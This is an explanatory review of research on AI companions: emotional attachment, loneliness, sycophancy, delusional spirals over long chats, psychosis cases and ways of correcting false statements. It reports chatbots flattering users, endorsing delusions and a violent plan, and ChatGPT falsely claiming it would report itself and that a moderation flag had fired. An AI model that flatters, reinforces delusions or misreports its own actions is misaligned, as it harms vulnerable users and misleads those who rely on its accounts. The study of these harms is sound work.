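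The same dial also made the model more sycophantic. In tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though participants experienced a narrower range of settings. Most other test scores, including those for knowledge and reasoning, stayed fairly stable within the range used in the trials. A developer who makes a companion better at forming bonds may also make it more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. The risk from false statements could rise even if attached users were no more gullible than anyone else.

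Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University suspect that attachment makes people more open to harmful suggestions. For now, this is a hypothesis motivating their project, which uses court documents and simulated conversations to study how relationships with AI companions develop (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*).

Emotional dependence may have only a modest effect on whether users believe false answers to simple factual questions. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 changed the minds of most people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. If people believe a chatbot this readily before they become attached to it, attachment can't increase their belief much. Attachment might matter more when a user has caught the chatbot in an error and is deciding whether to trust it again.

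A month-long trial like this one could test that possibility by adding a final session where the chatbot gives some harmless wrong answers. A comparison group would get the same answers from an unfamiliar chatbot. If people believed more of the wrong answers when they came from the chatbot they knew, and the gap was widest for the relationship-seeking versions, attachment would be a plausible explanation. Researchers could not ethically give false advice about a marriage or an illness, although attachment may matter most on those subjects.

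### Do users who are attached check less?

In one experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots in general checked fewer answers, but they had no relationship with the chatbot. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who were dependent on AI with others who were not. The typical member of each group rated the statement that chatbots make many errors 4 out of 5. This suggests that dependent users know chatbots can be wrong, but they may still not check the answer in front of them. The study covered dependence on AI for any purpose, including work, not only emotional dependence.

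In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out histories that consisted only of storytelling. Several people read each history and marked any of 14 behaviours that could be signs of unhealthy emotional reliance, along with any harm that seemed to arise from the relationship.

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. The researchers counted how often each common behaviour occurred alongside a harm.

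| User's behaviour | Times it appeared | Times it occurred with a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of their private life | 608 | 26 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 27 |
| Trusting its personal advice or assessments | 201 | 21 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 25 |
| Letting it judge emotionally important matters | 87 | 20 |

*Source: Nguyen and colleagues.*

When users trusted the companion's judgement, a harm occurred alongside that trust about one time in ten, so the researchers saw no harm in most cases. The ratio was highest, at nearly one in four, when users asked the companion to judge something for them, such as whether their reaction to a partner was justified. One man kept asking a "Psychologist" character whether he should still try to see a girl he liked. A woman told her companion, in the researchers' paraphrase, that she would hold it responsible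 if her relationship ended badly.

These counts do not show that trust caused the harm. Only 12 people account for all of the harm, and five conversations account for most of the reliance behaviours. The researchers also counted dependency as a harm, and it makes up 11 of the 21 cases involving trust. Those 11 cases show only that people who trust a companion's advice also come back for more.

Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether the companions' statements were true. In some conversations, the advice seems sensible. A character called Lexa encouraged one woman to seek support from other people and see a therapist. The suggestion upset her because she couldn't afford a therapist, and the researchers counted her reaction among the negative emotions that arose in the conversation. A study of false statements would have to separate such cases from cases where a companion was wrong.

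### Loneliness and other people

Lonely people use AI companions more and have fewer friends who could correct a companion's mistakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of 1,131 Character.AI users, some of whom donated chat histories. Users with smaller offline social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the app. Using it for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing, especially when the use was intensive or users disclosed a lot about themselves.

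*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (2026) describes a study in which Danish high school students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than non-users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a combined analysis of 21 papers that links loneliness and chatbot use in both directions. Lonelier people may turn to chatbots, and heavy use may leave them lonelier.

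These links do not show how much isolation companions cause. Someone who has just moved to a new city may have few friends and use a chatbot because of the move. The randomized evidence is more reassuring, since Kirk and colleagues found that a friendlier chatbot did not worsen people's loneliness or social connections over four weeks. But their participants talked to it for at most ten minutes a day, which left plenty of time for friends, so someone who spends whole evenings with a companion could be affected differently.

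A companion can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. They also found reductions over a week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. These findings are consistent with the small improvements in mood in the four-week trial, and this relief may be enough for someone who only needs to get through a bad evening.

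The evidence on longer use is less clear. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a 28-day trial that assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT. The paper reporting the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. That reduction contrasts with the UK trial, where reliance rose after emotional conversations, although the two studies measured different things and compared emotional conversations with different alternatives.

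With false statements, the main concern is whether users stop talking to the people who could correct them. There is little direct evidence that they do. Users said they no longer needed to talk to others in only five of the 114 conversations in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. However, people who withdraw may not tell the chatbot, and a chat history can't show whether they still see their friends.

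Some companions may bring users closer to other people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports that one user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another user came to find real people disappointing by comparison. The same app could therefore increase one teenager's contact with other people and reduce another's.

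### The emotional price of doubt

Losing a companion can hurt badly. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many ChatGPT users found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users described their chatbot as gone or as having become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "can't cope".

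These reactions can come from users who feel very close to their companion. In another study, described by the HBS AI Institute, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships.

A user who expects this much pain has a motive to avoid thoughts that might lead to it. But the posts are about losing a companion, and doubting one of its statements usually does not mean losing it. The man with the missed week of work can find out that his companion was wrong about employment law and talk to it again that evening. Doubt hurts more when the statement is about the relationship, such as a promise that the companion will always be there or a claim that it loves him. Attachment might therefore do more to keep users from doubting false statements about the companion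 itself than mistakes about the law, but no experiment has compared the two.

The study of teenagers complicates this explanation. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. Several users knew that their chatbot was artificial and still felt guilt or grief. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real" (the researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the users).

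The result is worrying because it suggests that reminding users a companion is software may not prevent emotional harm. It is also mildly encouraging. If people can keep a bond while knowing what the chatbot is, they can accept the truth without losing the relationship, so they have less reason to resist it. Users like Micky Small, who had come to depend on one particular story being true, may have the most to lose by doubting.

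Some users also lost track of what was real. One reported remembering an event but not knowing whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. This resembles the false memories researchers have produced in the laboratory, except that it concerned the user's own life. It is a single unverified account, and people also confuse memories with dreams and films.

The posts cannot show how common these experiences are. The researchers searched for terms associated with attachment, distress and overuse, so their sample contains far more problems than a random sample of teenagers would. They also could not verify anyone's age.

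### Is it really dependence?

Critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful concept. Shen (2026) notes their objection that there is too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning, but warns that real problems could go undiagnosed. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews possible causes, such as emotional attachment and instant rewards, without treating problematic use as an established diagnosis. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for people who can't adapt when a particular companion changes, but acknowledges that it has not been shown to be a syndrome.

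The research behind the concept of emotional dependence is fairly weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical records and rated 16 as lower-value evidence and six as moderate. Most of the research measured people at a single point in time, so it can't show whether distress came before or after heavy use. Yan selected and rated the papers alone, and other reviewers might have made different choices.

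Emotional dependence is also hard to measure. Many questionnaires adapt questions about addiction to social media or smartphones, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that some of them may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A programmer who can't finish a day's work without ChatGPT could score highly on questions about craving and withdrawal without being emotionally attached to it.

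This may explain some null results. In a study summarized in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, dependence on chatbots was not significantly associated with mental wellbeing, whereas dependence on smartphones was strongly linked to depression and anxiety. But according to the summary's conclusion, people dependent on chatbots reported more of both, so the result is hard to interpret. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, the typical dependent participant and the typical non-dependent participant both gave the lowest possible rating to the statement that chatbots had damaged their relationships.

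Other studies do find signs of emotional dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a survey of 123 Replika users in which those with a better relationship with their companion also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The participants came from social media groups for companion users, where strong attachment is probably more common than among users generally. One of the teenage posts describes a panic attack after the site went down, and another describes daily use that cut into sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. These accounts fit the ordinary meaning of emotional dependence, whether or not psychiatrists recognize it as a disorder.

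Emotional dependence can make a false statement more dangerous even when the dependence isn't an illness. A user could be healthy by clinical standards and still ask only their companion whether to leave a job. The unresolved question of whether dependence counts as an illness matters more for estimating how many people are at risk.

### Who is most vulnerable?

Serious attachment seems to be rare among users of general-purpose chatbots, but those products have many users. Bengio and colleagues report that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* puts the number of weekly users at around 810 million, so about 1.2 million people would show these signs. The share is probably higher on apps designed for companionship. Signs of attachment in a conversation don't show that a person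 is dependent or has believed anything false.

The clearest risk factor is probably a lack of other support. *Human 2.0?* describes a survey of people who had used AI friendship apps. Those who relied on the apps too much also tended to be lonelier and more afraid of social judgement. Such a user could know several people to ask about a chatbot's claim but be too afraid to ask them. These users also valued the wellbeing they got from the relationship, so it is hard to tell them that the app is simply bad for them.

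Heavy users are another group to watch because dependence tends to go with time spent using a companion. It is particularly hard to tell which causes the other, and the products may be designed to increase use. Heavy users also see more false statements, even if they check each one as carefully as other users do. If a companion makes a false statement in one of every hundred replies, someone who receives 20 replies a day will see about six a month, while someone who receives 200 will see about 60.

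Teenagers may be vulnerable because they want support without asking their parents for it. In the posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, chatbots were available when an adult, a friend or an appointment was not. This helps if the advice is good, but the adult who might have noticed bad advice never hears about it. Some of the teenagers used companions for creativity or to cope with hard times, and objected to losing access altogether. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out. Removing a companion without offering other help could therefore hurt some of the people the removal is meant to protect.

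However, serious harm does not require emotional dependence. Bue's conversation with Billie was too short for a long attachment to form, and Allan Brooks's delusion was about mathematics, not a bond with ChatGPT. A company that looked only for users who miss their chatbot or say they love it might have found Small but could easily have overlooked both men.

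## How do false beliefs grow over long conversations?

Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT lasted 300 hours, far longer than the conversations in the persuasion experiments. Over a conversation that long, a false belief can grow even if no single reply is very convincing, because each agreement shapes what the user and the chatbot write next. Chat logs from people who became deluded fit this explanation, and doctors have described chatbots encouraging patients' delusions. But most of those patients had other risk factors for mental illness. Nobody knows how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether they can do so in a healthy person.

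In the standard psychiatric definition, a delusion is a belief that does not change when evidence contradicts it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can include delusions and hearing or seeing things that aren't there.

### How the loop works

Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop between a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies. A typical round goes like this:

1. The user offers an idea, often tentatively, such as that a pattern in some numbers might mean something.
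2. The chatbot agrees and elaborates, perhaps by giving the pattern a name and explaining why it matters.
3. The user returns with more confidence and treats the chatbot's additions as established.
4. The app includes the exchange in the text from which the chatbot produces its next reply, or stores a summary of it for later conversations.

The last step makes the error hard to correct, because after a few rounds the conversation contains pages in which the user and the chatbot both treat the idea as true. Starting a new conversation would remove this influence, unless the app's stored notes bring it back.

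Some users carry false beliefs into new conversations. In one log that Moore and colleagues studied, a user asked the chatbot for a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, reports that many clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single turning point.

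### What ten agreements are worth

Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that he has made a great discovery, which is odds of 1 to 19. He discusses it with a chatbot ten times, and it agrees every time. If he treats each agreement as independent evidence that doubles the odds, then

odds after ten agreements = (1 ÷ 19) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 54 to 1

and he is now 98% sure. But an agreement should double the odds only if the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a real discovery as with an imaginary one. The general rule is

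new odds = old odds × [P(chatbot agrees | discovery is real) ÷ P(chatbot agrees | discovery is imaginary)]

If the chatbot would have agreed either way, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. His confidence should still be 5%, no matter how many times the chatbot agrees.

Real chatbots fall somewhere in between, since they sometimes object. But even if the first agreement is evidence, the later ones may not be, because the chatbot produces them from a text that already contains its earlier agreement. Ten mathematicians who hadn't spoken to each other would give independent answers. If only the chatbot's first agreement counts, he should stop at odds of 2 to 19, a probability of just under 10%.

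People can easily mistake a chatbot's replies for new evidence because it rarely repeats itself word for word, and each reply adds an implication or a detail. This may have happened to Micky Small when ChatGPT kept adding to the story of her soulmate.

### Can a flattering chatbot mislead a perfect reasoner?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Their basic model makes these assumptions:

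- A question has two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts out 50% sure of each, and the true answer is "safe".
- In each round she voices one of the answers, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
- The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
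- With probability π, the chatbot flatters her by giving whichever reply best supports the answer she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
- She believes the chatbot is always impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted the conversations in which she became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

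Each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% ÷ 40%) toward either the true or the false answer. She reaches 99% certainty in the false answer after 12 more replies have supported it than the true one. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is below 1%. With a chatbot that always flatters, the replies are unrelated to the truth, and she became sure of the false answer in half the conversations. Flattery in only 10% of rounds raised the rate significantly above the impartial chatbot's.

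A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled her less often than the flattering chatbot at every rate tested. Random inventions sometimes push a mistaken user back towards the truth, while flattering ones push her further in the direction she already leans.

### True facts and forewarned users

When the flattering chatbot could report only true evidence, it misled the user less often, but the rate still rose with π because the chatbot could choose which facts to report. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one supports the false answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Once the user leans toward the false answer, the chatbot can usually find a true fact that supports her view, while an impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time.

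They also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates from its replies how often it does so. She formed false beliefs much less often. A chatbot that flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds still misled her more often than an impartial one, but at higher rates she usually noticed and gave its replies little weight. Chatbots that flattered her by selecting true facts misled her more often than those that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

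The paper's title makes the danger to perfect reasoners sound greater than it is. The first user calculates perfectly but has a false belief about the chatbot, the same mistake the man made with his ten agreements. The forewarned user doesn't have that false belief, so her risk must be small. Someone who correctly understands her source and is 99% sure of something will be wrong about one time in a hundred. The chatbot can therefore make her 99% sure of something false in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over every level of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

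The model also leaves out outside influences, such as friends and newspapers. Its user starts out 50% sure that she has overturned physics, which few people would be. Making her more sceptical at the start lowers the rates, but the researchers found the same pattern. Real users may also do worse than the model's forewarned user. Transcripts show that Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, both suspected their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

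### What chat logs show

The best evidence from real conversations comes from the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues collected. Some volunteered between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey about how chatbots might cause unintended harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the remaining logs can show what happens in delusional conversations but not how many conversations become delusional.

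In these logs, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as very important, for example by predicting that an idea would become extremely valuable. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, although people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write such messages. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

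In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same set of messages to test whether users and chatbots influence each other. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, and 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages did. They then built a statistical model that predicted each label from the earlier ones and separated four kinds of influence.

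| Influence | Typical increase in the odds of a delusional message | Turns until half the influence of a message is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier messages on the chatbot | ×3.0 | 2.5 |
| User's earlier messages on the user | ×1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on the user | ×1.5 | 0.8 |
| User's earlier messages on the chatbot | ×1.3 | 0.5 |

*The increases are converted from the average accumulated influence over all conversations. Source: Mehta and colleagues.*

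The model fitted the logs significantly worse when it assumed that chatbots had no influence on users. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep a delusion going. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user sets it in motion.

A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to stay consistent with what it has already said, as the last step of the loop would predict. This complicates the usual explanation that chatbots just agree with whatever the user said last. Developers normally want consistency, since a companion that changed its story every few minutes would be useless, but here it preserves the error.

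The study shows that the chatbots' messages help predict users' later messages, but not that they cause them. For example, a user who sleeps less each night might write increasingly strange messages, and the chatbot might respond to the change before the software labels the user's messages as delusional. The chatbot would then appear to lead the user, even though the illness caused the changes in both their messages. Also, when the software labelled a user's message as delusional in the validation sample, most human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. An experiment could settle whether the chatbots' messages have an effect, but deliberately encouraging people's delusions would be unethical.

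Most of the messages whose model is known came from the now-retired GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) had newer models continue 677 conversation excerpts from 18 such users. The models still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals. Because the conversations were fixed, the test could not measure how the users would have responded to the new replies.

### A thinking tool that feels like a companion

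Agreement accumulates through the loop, but that doesn't explain why people give so much weight to agreement from a machine. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) argues that a chatbot is both a tool that people think with and an apparent companion who shares their view of the world.

The first role comes from the theory of distributed cognition, according to which thinking can extend beyond the brain to objects and other people. Its best-known example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. Osler imagines an Otto who uses a chatbot instead. If the chatbot lists a nonexistent museum among his favourite places, he will "remember" the museum and wander around Manhattan looking for it, because the chatbot's list is part of how he remembers.

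Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can tell users that they are right. People often rely on one another to check what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise may ask their partner whether they hear it too, and a "yes" means that the noise probably isn't tinnitus. A chatbot can give the same "yes" without having heard anything. It usually starts from the user's account, so if someone asks how to recover an inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, it may suggest a lawyer without questioning whether the inheritance exists. The belief then feels shared, although only the user has any contact with the facts.

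Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his girlfriend on Replika. Unlike a diary, Sarai could express approval of him and his plan. When he told it that he was an assassin, it said it was impressed, and it called his plan "very wise". When he asked whether it still loved him, it said it did.

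Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Osler speculates that Sarai's approval helped Chail act on his delusion by making it feel like part of a shared world. One case isn't enough to test this, especially since doctors found that Chail had psychosis and depression and was hearing voices. The mixed results on warmth and persuasion don't settle the question either, because the participants in those studies were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, while Osler is writing about people who already treat a chatbot like a person.

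### Was the illness already there?

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) doubt that chatbots have produced a new illness. Patients have long built the technology of their time into their delusions. In 1810 a doctor described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, doctors should be seeing many more cases, because so many people use chatbots. People who are becoming ill may instead seek out long conversations with a chatbot.

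The argument from numbers can't rule out a rare effect, because many people develop psychosis every year for other reasons and a few extra cases would be hard to notice among them. It only works against a common effect. The historical comparison is also inexact, since the air loom never answered Matthews or helped him develop his theory.

Nielsen and Osler accept that chatbots can do harm. They propose the term "existential drift" for a gradual change in what a person experiences as real and ordinary, which need not involve psychosis or even a delusion. A chatbot with no independent view of the world can make users feel that they share a reality with someone while they move further from everyone else. This concept keeps the core of Osler's earlier account without claiming that the chatbot must cause an illness.

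Some clinical cases clearly began with illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and given him medicine for six weeks, with limited improvement, before his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

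A chatbot can still harm someone who is already ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s and attributes his mania to drugs or another substance. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could delay recovery whatever caused his illness.

In other cases the order is less clear. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months before they took her to hospital. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived with delusions of grandeur, but also with a week of total insomnia, confusion and a slight fever, which can point to a physical illness. The messages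 came before the crisis, but that alone doesn't show they caused it.

### The San Francisco case

The most informative published case comes from the University of California, San Francisco, where Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025, *You're Not Crazy*) had both the patient's medical history and her chat logs. The patient, whom they call Ms A, was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and an antidepressant.

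After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o for various tasks. During another sleepless night, she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She gave it more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It then produced a long list of his online traces and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

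A few hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated and believed that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions disappeared with antipsychotic medicine, and she went home after seven days.

Her delusions returned three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and after she had lost sleep while flying. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement.

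López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* quotes Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists, on three ways chatbot use and psychosis might be related. Heavy use could be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It could trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it could worsen an illness, or bring it on sooner, in someone already predisposed.

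Ms A's first episode is hard to explain by her illness alone, because in the chat log ChatGPT first warned her correctly, then encouraged her as she pressed it. Her relapse suggests that she was predisposed, since she was again short of sleep and taking the stimulant, but ChatGPT mostly didn't encourage her that time. It therefore seems most likely that ChatGPT aggravated an existing vulnerability. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

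### How common is it?

The largest search of medical records so far found few patients whose psychosis appeared to have worsened through chatbot use. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read the notes of the matching patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 such cases, or 0.013% of everyone whose notes they searched.

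The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusion. The chatbot seemed to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three, and one case fitted no category. They based these judgements on doctors' notes rather than chat logs, and nobody has validated the categories clinically.

Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients who had used chatbots for ordinary things like recipes. People may be especially vulnerable when psychosis is beginning. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life when they first see psychosis in that person. The first episode was rarely the patient's first psychiatric problem, since 25 of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medicine.

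The 0.013% figure probably underestimates how many patients chatbots have affected, because the search could find only cases in which someone mentioned AI and a doctor wrote it down. It also covers everyone in mental health care, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher. It excludes users who never saw a psychiatrist. A similar search of psychiatrists' notes in Denmark, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful.

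Bergson and colleagues consider their figure consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers one week and counts possible signs in conversations, whatever their cause. Among 810 million weekly users, it would come to about 570,000 people, many of whom would have been ill without ChatGPT. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 cases, but that count can't provide a rate either, because people chose to report them and nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

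*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence suggests how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms. To estimate how much the chatbot contributed, researchers would also need to follow similar people who didn't use one, including some who were losing sleep or had recently lost a close relative.

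## How can false statements be prevented or corrected?

In a short experiment, a clear correction greatly reduced belief in a chatbot's false claim, whoever delivered it. Preventing false statements is harder. Telling a model to be accurate makes it much less sycophantic but often makes it ignore people's feelings. Telling people that they are talking to a machine seems to do little for those who already know. Researchers have tested these measures mostly in single conversations, so it is uncertain how well they work in a long relationship.

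### Who should correct the mistake?

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them its favourite cuisine was Italian. Drew also made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from a web page, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

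| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Trust in Drew | Drew's perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Drew | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

*Average ratings on seven-point scales. Source: Sen and Lee.*

The differences in belief could easily be due to chance, so the three corrections worked about equally well, although a study this size could have missed a modest difference. Trust and perceived expertise were clearly higher when Drew corrected itself.

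The researchers recruited 120 people, 40 for each group, but their published correlations imply that they analysed only 102, with 33 in the self-correction group, 33 in the expert group and 36 in the web page group. They do not explain in the main text what happened to the other 18. If the people missing from the self-correction group were the ones Drew had annoyed most, the results would make self-correction look better than it is.

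Participants also rated their trust only at the end, so the experiment shows that trust was higher after self-correction than after the other corrections, but not whether it stayed at its level before the mistake. Some comments suggest that outside corrections damaged trust, and that a chatbot's warm manner may count against it once somebody else exposes its error. One person thought Drew had seemed credible "because he was so pleasant", and another decided that the friendliness had been a cover for lying.

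Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more, but only when Drew corrected itself. The correlation was 0.38 in that group and close to zero in the other two. This suggests that a user's bond with a companion can help a correction succeed, but the researchers did not control how much people disclosed, and the difference between the self-correction and expert groups was only just significant. They also report that four measures of the conversation explained 82.5% of the differences in belief change, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation that explains about 15%. The chats lasted 15 minutes, which is too short to produce the attachment that some users feel after a year.

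### When keeping trust is a problem

Keeping users' trust after an error is useful only if the chatbot's later statements are reliable. The researchers had planned both Drew's error and the correction, so neither was evidence of Drew's reliability. Several participants nevertheless took the correction as evidence that Drew was honest or improving. One wrote that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". A real chatbot's apology is also weak evidence of improvement. A language model does not usually learn from a single conversation, so it may make the same mistake with the next user, or with the same user once its notes no longer include the exchange.

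*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT falsely promised Allan Brooks that it would report itself. When Brooks doubted the promise, ChatGPT insisted that his distress "automatically triggers" a critical moderation flag, which was also false. Anyone reassured by its apparent willingness to admit fault would have had more reason to believe this second falsehood. Adler advises companies not to mislead users about what their products can do.

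Evidence that a system has improved may be a better basis for trust than an apology. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated errors, but evidence of better performance raised it above its original level. To follow this principle, a companion could state what was wrong, link to an independent source so that users don't have to rely on the companion alone, and say that it might make the same mistake again.

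Self-correction also has a practical limit, because somebody has to notice the mistake. The researchers knew that the claim about spinach was false. A company could have a second system check factual claims and pass any corrections to the companion, but neither system could check what happened at a user's school play.

### Telling a model to be accurate

The simplest way to prevent false statements is to add an instruction to the system prompt. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by instructing them to prioritize accuracy. Another language model played the user in 500 conversations, each with five messages and five replies. In 390, the simulated user pressed for unjustified agreement or praise. The other 110 tested whether the model gave warranted support, meaning that it acknowledged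 what the user had shared, described it accurately and left personal decisions to the user.

Another model graded the transcripts. For sycophancy, it identified the sentence that most favoured the user's wishes and checked whether the advice would change without it. For support, it ignored the warm words and checked whether the rest of the reply still addressed the particular user. A reply that followed "I'm so sorry to hear that" with generic advice would fail the support test.

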